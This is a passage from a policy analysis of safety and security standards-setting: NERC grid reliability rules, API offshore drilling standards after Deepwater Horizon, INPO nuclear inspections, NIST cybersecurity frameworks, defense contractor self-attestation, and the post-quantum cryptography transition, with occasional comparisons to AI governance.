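A solar storm disturbs the earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through the ground and into long power lines. These currents can overheat large transformers and destabilize the voltage. In March 1989, a storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for nine hours. A storm in 1859 was probably much stronger, but the telegraph was the only network it could damage.

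NERC had no mandatory standard on solar storms until FERC ordered one in May 2013. FERC split the work into two stages, so that operators would at least have emergency procedures while engineers argued about equipment. The second stage required a number for the worst storm that a utility should plan for. NERC's team chose a storm that should occur about once in 100 years, although its main data were some 20 years of magnetic measurements from northern Europe. It extrapolated from these to a ground-level electric field of 8 volts per kilometer, which utilities adjust for their location:

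Planning field = 8 × *α* × *β*

Here *α* falls with distance from the magnetic pole, and *β* depends on how well the local ground conducts electricity. At a magnetic latitude of 50 degrees, *α* is about 0.3. If the ground there matches the reference case, so that *β* is 1, a utility plans for about 2.4 volts per kilometer.

Critics argued that the benchmark was too low. NERC's team had averaged the field over a wide area, which smooths out local peaks that could destroy a transformer. FERC approved the standard in September 2016, but ordered NERC to stop relying on averaged data alone. NERC then added a second test at 12 volts per kilometer, 50 percent stronger than the first. Utilities had several years to complete their studies, and those that find a weakness can take up to four more years to install equipment.

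The strongest storm in two decades arrived in May 2024 and caused no major blackout. It was weaker than the 1989 storm, so it provides little evidence about whether 8 or 12 is the right number. Extrapolating in this way would be harder for AI, because AI systems change every few months, while the physics of solar storms stays the same.

In 2015, Congress also allowed the energy secretary to act without the committees in an emergency. Under the U.S. Code section *Critical electric infrastructure security*, the secretary can order protective measures if the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a solar storm.

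### Attacks on substations and computer networks

In April 2013, gunmen fired more than 100 rounds at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. Operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The attack got little national attention until February 2014, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a former FERC chairman considered it a serious threat to the grid. On March 7, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard.

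NERC drafted the standard and put it to an industry vote within 77 days. The standard requires a transmission owner to identify the substations whose loss could cause a cascading failure, and an outside party checks the list. The owner then assesses the threats to each substation and writes a security plan, which another outside party reviews. FERC approved the standard that November after objecting to the word "widespread" in the draft, which covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. The term was undefined, and FERC feared that owners would use it to leave some substations out.

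The deadline clearly helped, but so did the fact that this is a process standard. A committee can agree on a procedure much more quickly than on the thickness of a wall. The standard also leaves out substations that matter only locally. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers without threatening the wider grid. NERC reviewed the standard and concluded in April 2023 that its instructions for assessing risk needed improvement. The resulting revision took until June 2026 to reach NERC's board for adoption.

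Cybersecurity standards have been mandatory for the grid since January 2008, when FERC approved NERC's first set of eight. Oil and gas pipelines did not have binding cybersecurity rules until much later. Utilities must classify their computer systems by how much harm a compromise could do to the grid, control access to them, train staff and plan for recovery. The most important systems have the strictest requirements.

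However, attackers can act before a standard is voted on. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many companies and agencies trusted. A utility that monitored only the edge of its network could miss an intruder who arrived this way. In January 2023, FERC ordered a standard on monitoring inside the network. It approved the standard in June 2025 but told NERC to extend it to more systems. The extension was also on the NERC board's agenda in June 2026.

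### Did the grid become more reliable?

North America has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but such blackouts are too rare for their absence to show whether the new rules prevented one. From 1965 to 2007, two blackouts each cut off at least 30 million people, an average of about one every 21 years. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, there would still have been a roughly 40% chance of seeing none in the 19½ years since.

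Smaller failures provide more data, but the evidence is mixed. Trees growing into major transmission lines now cause only a few outages in a typical year. NERC's statistics also show that protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment, misfire less often than they did in the early 2010s. These are the best signs that mandatory standards have worked, because the standards directly address both problems.

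In September 2011, a switching error in Arizona started a cascade that reached San Diego within 11 minutes and cut off 2.7 million customers. Investigators found that the system had been unable to survive a single failure, and that operators could not see enough of what was happening on neighboring networks. Both problems had contributed to the 2003 blackout, and by 2011 utilities could be fined for breaking the rules against them.

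Average hours without power are a poor test of section 215. Most interruptions start on local distribution lines, which the law excludes, and a bad hurricane season can outweigh all other causes in the statistics. Reporting rules have also changed since 2007, so part of any trend may come from changes in what companies count.

Utilities also had their own reasons to improve. After the 2003 blackout, they bought better monitoring software and trained their operators, in many cases before the rules became binding. No comparable American grid kept voluntary rules, so we can't compare results with and without the mandate. The case for mandatory rules therefore rests mainly on the blackout itself rather than on the statistics since, because a company broke rules that might have prevented the blackout and faced no penalty.

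### Data centers and the attempt to speed up

On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched from the grid to their own generators after a routine disturbance. It was the largest event of its kind in the history of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Data centers switch to protect their computers, but the sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much generation, which pushes up voltage and frequency.

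NERC had been studying such events since 2022 and issued an alert in September 2025. In March 2026 it gave FERC a plan to write three standards by the end of the year, and in May it issued a stronger alert with a list of essential actions. FERC made the timetable for the standards binding on July 16, six days before the event in PJM's territory. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", according to its order, quoted in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026).

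Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computing facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more and connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposal in November. FERC still has to approve it, so no mandatory standard was in force when the data centers dropped off the grid in July.

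NERC wants to make this pace normal. In 2022, its staff proposed letting the board order standards for urgent needs (NERC, 2022). Difficult projects on winter preparation and on solar and battery equipment then added to the pressure for change, according to Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*. The board set up a task force in February 2025 and accepted its final recommendations a year later.

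Under the new process, a technical committee screens proposals twice a year and drops those that don't address a real and urgent risk. Drafters consult the industry earlier, so the ballot mostly confirms an existing agreement. The ballot would change the most, with a body of about 24 members replacing the large pools that form for each standard, according to Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*.

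Some utilities fear that standards written faster will soon need correcting, and that a small body will miss problems that hundreds of voters would have caught. The American Public Power Association (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities, pointed out that the existing voters had to approve any change to the manual that governs the process. NERC took comments on the detailed rule changes in May and June 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*). FERC must also approve changes to NERC's rules.

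Faster balloting would have done little to shorten the longest delays, because most of the time passed before there was a draft to vote on. NERC spent years relying on guidelines for winter preparation, and nobody ordered a standard for solar storms until 24 years after one blacked out Quebec.

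## Offshore drilling and standards written by the industry's lobby group

The American Petroleum Institute (API) writes many of the technical standards that American drillers use and is also the oil and gas industry's main lobbyist in Washington. NERC, by contrast, writes the power grid's rules but leaves lobbying to the utilities' trade associations. In April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people and releasing about four million barrels of oil. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. Its *Lessons Learned* (2011) concluded that API's lobbying had compromised its role as a standard-setter.

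API has published standards since 1924, and ANSI accredits its process for developing them. In *Innovations in Safety Since the 2010 Macondo Incident*, API adviser Hopkins (2015) told a House committee that 224 API standards covered offshore operations and that federal regulations incorporated more than 100.

### Why the regulator relied on API

The federal government owns the oil and gas under most of the country's offshore waters and leases the rights to companies. Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) both collected the revenue and regulated safety. After two reorganizations, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) now regulates safety.

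BSEE says in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) that it incorporates standards by reference so that its rules can reflect accepted industry practice without getting longer. One example is RP 65, an API "recommended practice" on cementing deepwater wells through shallow sands that can force water into them. The Minerals Management Service's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2007) made it binding for that purpose.

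MMS would also have struggled to write such rules itself. In its New Orleans district, a single drilling engineer reviewed several hundred permit applications a year, including BP's for the well that blew out, according to the National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011).

### RP 75 and the voluntary years

In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then began to require a safety case from each operator, much like the assurance cases that the FDA later requested for infusion pumps. MMS introduced a related idea, a safety and environmental management program, in July 1991. Operators asked to develop and adopt it voluntarily, according to the Minerals Management Service's *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program* (1996). Many commenters urged the agency to postpone any regulation and let API write a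 standard (Minerals Management Service, 1994).

API published that standard, RP 75, in May 1993. It is a process standard, under which a company analyzes its hazards, controls changes to equipment and procedures, maintains critical equipment, trains workers, investigates incidents and audits its own program. In 1994 MMS promised not to regulate for two years while it watched how many companies took part, and in 1996 it added a third year (Minerals Management Service, 1997). The program remained voluntary after the third year ended.

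In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of offshore production reported that they had a program. By 2006 the share had fallen to about 60%, according to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), a rule from BOEMRE, the agency that briefly succeeded MMS. API ran the participation surveys itself, according to BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*. In 2009, 54% of operators had a program, but that figure is a share of companies rather than production, and the companies without a program were less active.

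MMS reopened the question in 2006 and proposed a rule in June 2009 that would have made four elements of RP 75 mandatory. That September, seven months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) replied that they saw "no compelling reason" for a mandate and that compulsory programs often turn into paperwork. They pointed out that the industry's injury rate had fallen by more than 80% since 1996. They had also read the 33 accident investigations that MMS relied on. Fourteen involved a loss of well control, and the two groups found it hard to see how a mandatory program would have changed the outcome.

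The worry about paperwork was reasonable, since all the most active operators already had a management program and BP's did not prevent the blowout. But the injury rate was poor evidence because it mostly measures accidents to individual workers. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that the company had measured and rewarded this kind of safety while neglecting its major hazards. Losses of well control were the more relevant measure for drilling, and the Gulf had 79 of them between 1996 and 2009, nearly six a year. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it cited a falling rate of harmful chatbot answers as evidence that it had controlled catastrophic risk.

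### What failed at the Macondo well

The Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo for BP, in 5,000 feet of water about 50 miles off Louisiana. Halliburton, BP's contractor, pumped cement down the steel pipe that lined the well, so that it would fill the bottom of the pipe and the gap between the pipe and the rock. The cement was supposed to hold back the oil and gas, but it did not seal the well. The Chief Counsel's Report calls this the root technical cause of the blowout, though it traces all the technical failures back to bad management.

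BP could have discovered the leak on April 20 through a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well and watches for anything flowing in. After the crew released the pressure, it should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 psi. BP's supervisors on the rig accepted an explanation from the crew of Transocean, the rig's owner. BP's engineers later called that explanation impossible. The crew then replaced the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding the oil and gas down, with lighter seawater. By the time anyone activated the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, gas had passed it.

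Federal rules covered few of these steps. They required the cement to extend a set distance above the oil and gas, but they did not require BP to test the cement mixture or run a negative pressure test. They also contained nothing about foamed cement, which is lightened with nitrogen bubbles and which Halliburton used in part of the well.

### The cementing standard that came a month late

MMS reviews found that cementing problems were the leading contributor to well control incidents from 1992 to 1996. In August 2000, MMS challenged a new API work group to improve the industry's cementing practices. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former MMS official, the members disagreed, and some wanted a less rigorous text. API did not publish the resulting document, RP 65-2, until May 2010, a month after the blowout.

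The blog argues that the standard would probably have prevented the disaster if API had finished it in time and the companies had complied. The standard requires a risk assessment before anyone uses foamed cement and sets requirements for the valves and cement at the bottom of the pipe.

Compliance is the doubtful part of this argument. BP had already departed from several practices in the older RP 65, according to BSEE's account of the federal investigation. For instance, the crew left mud weighing 14.0 pounds per gallon at the bottom of the hole, beneath cement weighing 16.7. The heavier cement could sink and swap places with the mud, which RP 65 specifically warns against. BP also circulated only part of the mud through the well before cementing, although RP 65 recommends a full circulation.

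BP could have answered that RP 65 was written for shallow sediments, and MMS had made it binding only there. But BP also departed from its own engineering rules, which required a proven method of checking the cement's height unless the cement reached 1,000 feet above the oil and gas. BP planned for about 500 feet and skipped the check. Since BP overrode its own rule, it might also have ignored a new recommendation from API.

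The federal investigators concluded that the skipped check did not cause the blowout, because the cement outside the pipe held. If they were right, the new standard's provisions on foamed cement would have mattered less than those on the bottom of the pipe, where the cement was not foamed. The standard also anticipated less of the disaster than it appears to, because API revised it in December 2010 to include lessons from Macondo.

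The delay left a gap in the law because MMS had no finished standard to incorporate and did not write its own rule while it waited. Once RP 65-2 existed, the regulator made it binding within months. If it had been binding earlier, the New Orleans engineer could have demanded a risk assessment before approving BP's plans. The delay removed a chance to stop the blowout, but it did not cause the cement to fail or anyone to misread the pressure test.

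### The Commission's finding and API's reply

The Commission accepted that API had deep technical expertise, but objected that it regularly fought rules that regulators believed would make drilling safer, because those rules might cost its members money. API had led the opposition to mandatory safety management and had opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

Industry officials told the Commission that this had damaged the standards. One representative said that API's proposals increasingly failed to reflect "best industry practices" and instead expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. Because the Interior Department based its own rules on API's standards, the Commission concluded that these flaws had weakened the whole federal regulatory system.

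This evidence is limited because it consists largely of what unnamed officials said about their own trade association, and the Commission's chapter does not compare particular API standards with the best practice of the time. The history of RP 65-2 supports the charge, but it also suggests another cause. A committee that needs broad agreement lets its least careful members delay or dilute a standard. This can happen even if the organization never lobbies anyone and nobody abuses the process the way committee officials did with the boiler code.

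API replied on the day the Commission published its report. In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), API's Erik Milito said the Commission had done "a great disservice" to the industry's workers by judging the whole industry on one incident. Van Ryan, writing for API, added that it had developed more than 235 standards on exploration and production and that government regulations referred to 80 of them. Her post did not address the conflict between lobbying and setting standards. Hopkins later noted that anyone can read the safety standards online for free. Hopkins also defended the process as open, with experts from government and universities taking part, but an open process can still produce a weak standard.

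The Commission also reported that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies worked in both. Most such deaths do not involve blowouts, so the comparison is better evidence about general safety than about well control.

### The nuclear industry's alternative

The Commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute to supplement a stronger regulator. The model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants. The details below date from about 2010, when the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites.

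About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and spent two more on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how managers corrected mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it wanted plants to aim for more than compliance. It also matched industry salaries, which a government agency can rarely do. Its budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor.

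Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Around 40% received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 would lead to a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and revealed every grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot.

The utilities' mutual insurer could also see INPO's grades, and it charged lower premiums for the sites with the best ones. It would probably have withdrawn coverage from a company that left INPO.

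INPO also relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had the power to shut plants down. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers who slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and this peer pressure helped to remove several top executives.

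Plants became more reliable during INPO's first 30 years, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. How much INPO contributed is unclear, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned its dependence on industry money. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because INPO's grades are confidential.

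INPO's system for sharing lessons might have helped at Macondo. It posts useful findings on a private website without naming the plant. In December 2009, a Transocean rig in the North Sea had a close call much like the later blowout. A barrier passed its negative pressure test and then failed while the crew was replacing mud with seawater, but they closed the well in time. Transocean issued a warning on April 5, 2010. The Commission's investigators found no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had seen it before the blowout on April 20.

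### Where the analogy with drilling breaks

Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, so an inspector from one plant can understand another. Drilling rigs move between wells with different geology, and companies keep adopting new equipment. Oil companies range from global corporations to small independent producers, and they hire contractors for much of the critical work. BP, Halliburton and Transocean each had information about Macondo that the others needed.

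Competition is another obstacle. Oil companies may not want a rival's engineers to inspect technology that gives them an advantage, and their executives worried that joint safety work could lead to antitrust claims. Insurance also gave them less incentive to improve safety than it gave nuclear operators. Federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for most spill damages at $75 million, apart from cleanup costs and cases such as gross negligence, and no insurer had as much influence over the whole oil industry as the nuclear mutual had over nuclear operators.

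The regulator, MMS, was also weaker and lacked the expertise to do what the NRC did at Peach Bottom. The government did have one advantage offshore, which is that it controls access to the oil, so it could require a company to join a safety institute before receiving a lease.

The Commission called it "essential" that any such institute operate apart from API, arguing that a body with API's record of opposing reform could not credibly police its members. The AI companies planning their own standards body also have to decide whether to keep it separate from their lobbying.

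### What changed after 2010

In October 2010, the regulator, BOEMRE, made all of RP 75 mandatory, after proposing the year before to require only four of its elements. Most comments had asked it to keep the program voluntary, but BOEMRE replied that only a requirement would reach every operator. It could cite a company for violations, seek civil penalties where there was harm or a threat of it, and bar a company with pervasive problems from operating offshore. The rule let companies use their own qualified staff for audits, but a second rule in 2013 required an accredited outside auditor to lead the audits.

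The industry did create a safety organization, the Center for Offshore Safety, but API founded it, contrary to the Commission's advice. The center authorizes auditing firms, publishes guidance and collects incident data. It bases its work on RP 75, API's own consensus text.

A 2012 report by the National Academy of Engineering recommended combining a few prescriptive rules with a system in which companies manage risk to meet set goals. It also recommended that regulators approve the most dangerous steps in building and closing a well (summarized in National Academies, *Recommendations from Key Reports*, 2023). The National Academies' 2023 assessment of the reforms, which includes that summary as an appendix, concluded that offshore safety had improved since the blowout but that progress was uneven across the industry.

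In 2014 the Chemical Safety Board had asked API for a more specific standard, one that would make companies identify the equipment, tasks and staffing that prevent major accidents, set a measurable level of performance for each, and have someone independent verify them. API responded with a fourth edition of RP 75, published in 2019. In June 2025 the board closed its recommendation as "Acceptable Alternative Action" (Messer, 2025, *Board Action Report*). It decided that the new edition met all or most of the recommendation's objectives in different words, and it praised the Center for Offshore Safety. The board based its decision on what the document requires and on API's other work, and its summary gives no accident data showing that either has reduced the risk of a blowout.

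The fourth edition of RP 75 was also not legally binding when the board approved it. Federal rules still cited the third edition, from 2004, and BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed the switch to the fourth only as a planned proposal. RP 75 is one of 125 consensus standards that BSEE incorporates into its rules.

BSEE updated many of the others in June 2026, two and a half years after its proposed rule (2023). The new rule brings in the 2018 edition of API's standard on blowout preventers, according to NIST's entry for the rule (2026). The Interior Department has also proposed that future offshore drilling rules expire after five years unless it renews them. If it adopts that plan, a future rule making the newer RP 75 mandatory could later expire.

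## Cybersecurity frameworks and self-attestation

Critics blamed weak drilling standards partly on the fact that API, which wrote them, also lobbies for the oil industry. In cybersecurity, the main American author of standards is NIST, a federal agency that has no members and does not lobby.

NIST decides what to publish in its cybersecurity documents, so they are not private consensus standards. The agency holds workshops and publishes drafts for comment, and companies supply many of the ideas, but no committee votes on the text. Following the documents is voluntary for most private companies. Cybersecurity therefore shows how well voluntary guidance works when its author has no commercial stake in it.

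### A framework with no passing grade

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, dams and banks. NIST published it a year later. Version 1.1, in April 2018, added material on suppliers and self-assessment. Version 2.0, in February 2024, extended the framework to organizations of every kind.

The framework sorts security work into six functions: govern (added in 2024), identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 2.0 lists 106 outcomes under these functions, such as protecting stored data. It does not specify how strong the protection must be, and it refers readers to other documents, including private standards, for methods. An organization describes which outcomes it achieves now, chooses those it wants to achieve, and plans how to close the gap.

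Two water utilities could both use the framework correctly even if one required a password and a phone code for every remote login while the other accepted a password alone from everyone except administrators. The framework also describes four tiers of rigor, from "partial" to "adaptive", but no organization has to reach any of them, and NIST does not certify organizations that use the framework. NIST has since written a similar voluntary framework for AI.

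The framework is flexible so that one document can suit both a national bank and a small-town dam. Governments can also give it some legal weight. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it, and a 2018 Ohio law gives companies that reasonably conform to it a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has repeatedly tried to learn whether the framework helps. In 2018 it found that none of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had measured how widely companies in their sectors used it. By February 2022, eight years after the first version, the results for the 16 sectors were only a little better:

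| | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Agency had determined how widely the sector used the framework | 3 |
| Agency had taken first steps to find out | 4 |
| Agency had taken no steps | 9 |

Agencies for five sectors had begun to look for improvements that resulted from the framework. The other 11 sectors had none to report.

Missing measurements don't prove that the framework failed, and many security managers value it as a common vocabulary. But the agencies could not easily have measured much. They had no power to make companies answer surveys about a voluntary document. Use of the framework was also harder to count than the cracked plates in the boiler insurers' case, because "using the framework" can mean almost anything.

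### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security. It had the authority to issue binding rules but relied on voluntary guidelines, which it revised in 2018 to reflect NIST's framework. By then, cybersecurity standards had been mandatory for the power grid for ten years.

In December 2018, GAO warned that the TSA's pipeline security guidelines defined a "critical" facility so loosely that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had told the TSA they had none. The TSA branch that reviewed pipeline companies had also been badly understaffed, with only one employee in 2014.

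On May 7, 2021, criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and demanded a ransom. They had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial shut the pipeline down to keep the attack from spreading to its control equipment, and restarted it five days later. By then drivers had emptied thousands of filling stations. The company paid about $4.4 million, some of which the Justice Department recovered. Before the attack, Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity, citing the pandemic and an office move.

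The TSA issued its first emergency directive within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack in May 2021. Operators of critical pipelines had to report incidents to the government, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with guidelines that had been optional. A second directive in July 2021 required specific protective measures by specific dates. The TSA could act quickly because the law lets it issue security directives without first taking public comments.

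Operators objected that the second directive was too prescriptive. Some of its requirements suited office computers better than the machines that run pumps and valves, which a company may be unable to update without stopping the flow. The TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022 around four results:

- Separate the networks, so that the pipeline can keep running if someone breaks into the office computers.
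- Control who can reach critical systems.
- Monitor those systems for intruders.
- Fix known software flaws, with the most dangerous ones first.

Each operator now proposes its own way of achieving these results. Once the TSA approves the plan, the operator must follow it, and the TSA can inspect. This resembles a performance standard, although the results are harder to measure than the pressure in a boiler. The first required result addresses Colonial's problem, because the company stopped the pipeline without any sign that the attackers had reached its controls.

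The rewrite suggests that the industry's objections had some merit and a regulator in a hurry can write poor rules. But the operators' comments improved a rule they already had to follow. Before the attack, they could ignore the guidelines, and some did. In November 2024, the TSA proposed a permanent rule to replace the directives, which expire unless it renews them.

The TSA keeps the operators' plans confidential, with good reason, because they could help an attacker. As a result, outsiders can't tell how much safer the pipelines have become.

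### Contractors who graded themselves

Defense contractors had a binding requirement much earlier, but for years nobody routinely checked whether they met it. Many hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. Their contracts required them to protect it according to a NIST document, SP 800-171, by December 31, 2017. The version the Defense Department uses contains 110 requirements, which are far more specific than the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. By signing the contract, a company in effect attested that it complied.

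In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported on about ten contractors. Auditors found companies that did not enforce strong passwords, require a second proof of identity at login or fix known vulnerabilities. The department did not know which contractors met the requirements, because it had no process for checking. The sample is too small to estimate the overall failure rate, but every company in it had promised to take these basic measures.

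From late 2020, contractors had to give the department a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so a company that meets none scores −203. Companies usually still assessed themselves. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the true figure was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, after federal investigators had subpoenaed it, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

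That settlement came under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can receive a share of the money, so a company that lies in a self-attestation takes some risk. The Act does much less about a company that misunderstands a requirement or never looks closely at its own network.

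The department's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it announced in 2019 and then simplified after complaints about cost. The final contracting rule sets out four phases:

- November 10, 2025: new contracts can require a company to assess itself and have a senior official affirm the result.
- November 10, 2026: contracts involving more sensitive information generally require certification by an outside assessor.
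- November 10, 2027: the most sensitive work requires an assessment by the government.
- November 10, 2028: the requirements apply to all relevant contracts.

By that timetable, the program entered its second phase less than a month ago, almost nine years after the original compliance deadline. The department expects about 77,000 companies to need an outside certificate and about 143,000 to keep assessing themselves, mostly because the information they hold is less sensitive.

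A company needs at least 88 points to earn the certificate, and it must fix whatever is missing within 180 days. It can't postpone most requirements worth more than one point. Suppose a company meets every requirement except multifactor authentication, worth five points, and ten minor ones worth one point each. It scores 95 but fails, because stolen passwords are too common a way in for multifactor authentication to be postponed.

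Contractors choose and pay their assessors, which gives the assessors the same reason to be lenient that auditors of medical device companies have. NIST revised SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the department kept the 2020 edition for the program so that companies would not have to prepare for requirements that kept changing.

### Preparing for quantum computers

NIST did much better with a threat that had not yet harmed anyone. Most secure communication relies on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. For RSA, a widely used method, the problem is finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a known number.

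In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems behind most public-key encryption. Nobody is known to have built one big enough. *Getting Ready for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Barker, Polk and Souppaya, 2021) warned that such a machine would break nearly all modern public-key systems, and that nothing can protect encrypted material an adversary has already copied. A spy could therefore record traffic today and read it years later if such a machine is built.

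In December 2016, NIST asked cryptographers worldwide for replacements for the public-key algorithms that quantum computers could break. It accepted 69 complete proposals, published them and invited everyone to attack them. Over several rounds, researchers broke or weakened many of them. One candidate, SIKE, was still under consideration in July 2022 when two researchers in Belgium found a way to break one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards on August 13, 2024 (NIST, 2024).

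A participant in an online discussion, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, argued that NIST should have picked the most promising candidates instead of holding such a long competition. But SIKE is a good reason for caution, since an early decision might have put it into millions of devices. The same writer also feared that organizations would now have to deploy the first available software, bugs included, to meet the government's deadlines.

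The post-quantum project is the clearest success against a hazard with no past events to learn from. It had two unusual advantages: Shor had proved which cryptographic methods a large quantum computer would break, and experts could test each replacement by trying to break it.

### The December 2026 findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

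They had told the US government first, and officials reacted before the public statement. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning "quite rare".

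Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies also urged a faster transition. Eight large technology companies backed the US guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

The secrecy caused confusion. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said on December 3 that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later the companies confirmed the weaknesses, but did not confirm that anyone could use them to read ordinary traffic. Some commentators have guessed which algorithms are affected, but neither the government nor the companies have confirmed their guesses.

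People also confused the findings with work that Anthropic had published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the three new standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic said this work broke nothing in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in those two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the published research and remains confident in its standards. The third standard does not depend on lattices, and in 2025 NIST chose another non-lattice method as a backup, so a future discovery about lattices would still leave NIST with alternatives.

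NIST had prepared for quantum computers, and its standards were ready when a different threat appeared.

### Why replacement takes longer than drafting

NIST went from its first request to finished standards in less than eight years. Barker and colleagues estimated that full adoption takes "5 to 15 or more years" after publication even in the best case, which for these standards means 2029 to 2039 or later.

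Replacing SHA-1, a method of creating digital fingerprints for files, has taken even longer. NIST published a replacement in 2002. Researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1 in 2005 and demonstrated a practical attack in 2017. NIST plans to retire SHA-1 fully at the end of 2030, 28 years after the replacement became available.

Many organizations don't know where they use cryptography, since it is built into operating systems, payment terminals, door locks and software from other companies. Some equipment, such as that in power plants, stays in place for decades. Both ends of a connection must also support the new post-quantum method before either can drop the old one. Post-quantum methods also take more space. A common post-quantum signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve signature it replaces, and some devices and protocols can't fit the larger one.

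The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the resulting danger with a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years that migration will take and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. Some of the information will be exposed if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs seven years to migrate is already too late if the old encryption will fail within 27 years. Nobody knows how long the encryption will last (*z*), and the December findings suggest that *z* can fall suddenly. The hospital can do little about how long the records must stay private (*x*), so its only real choice is to shorten the migration (*y*).

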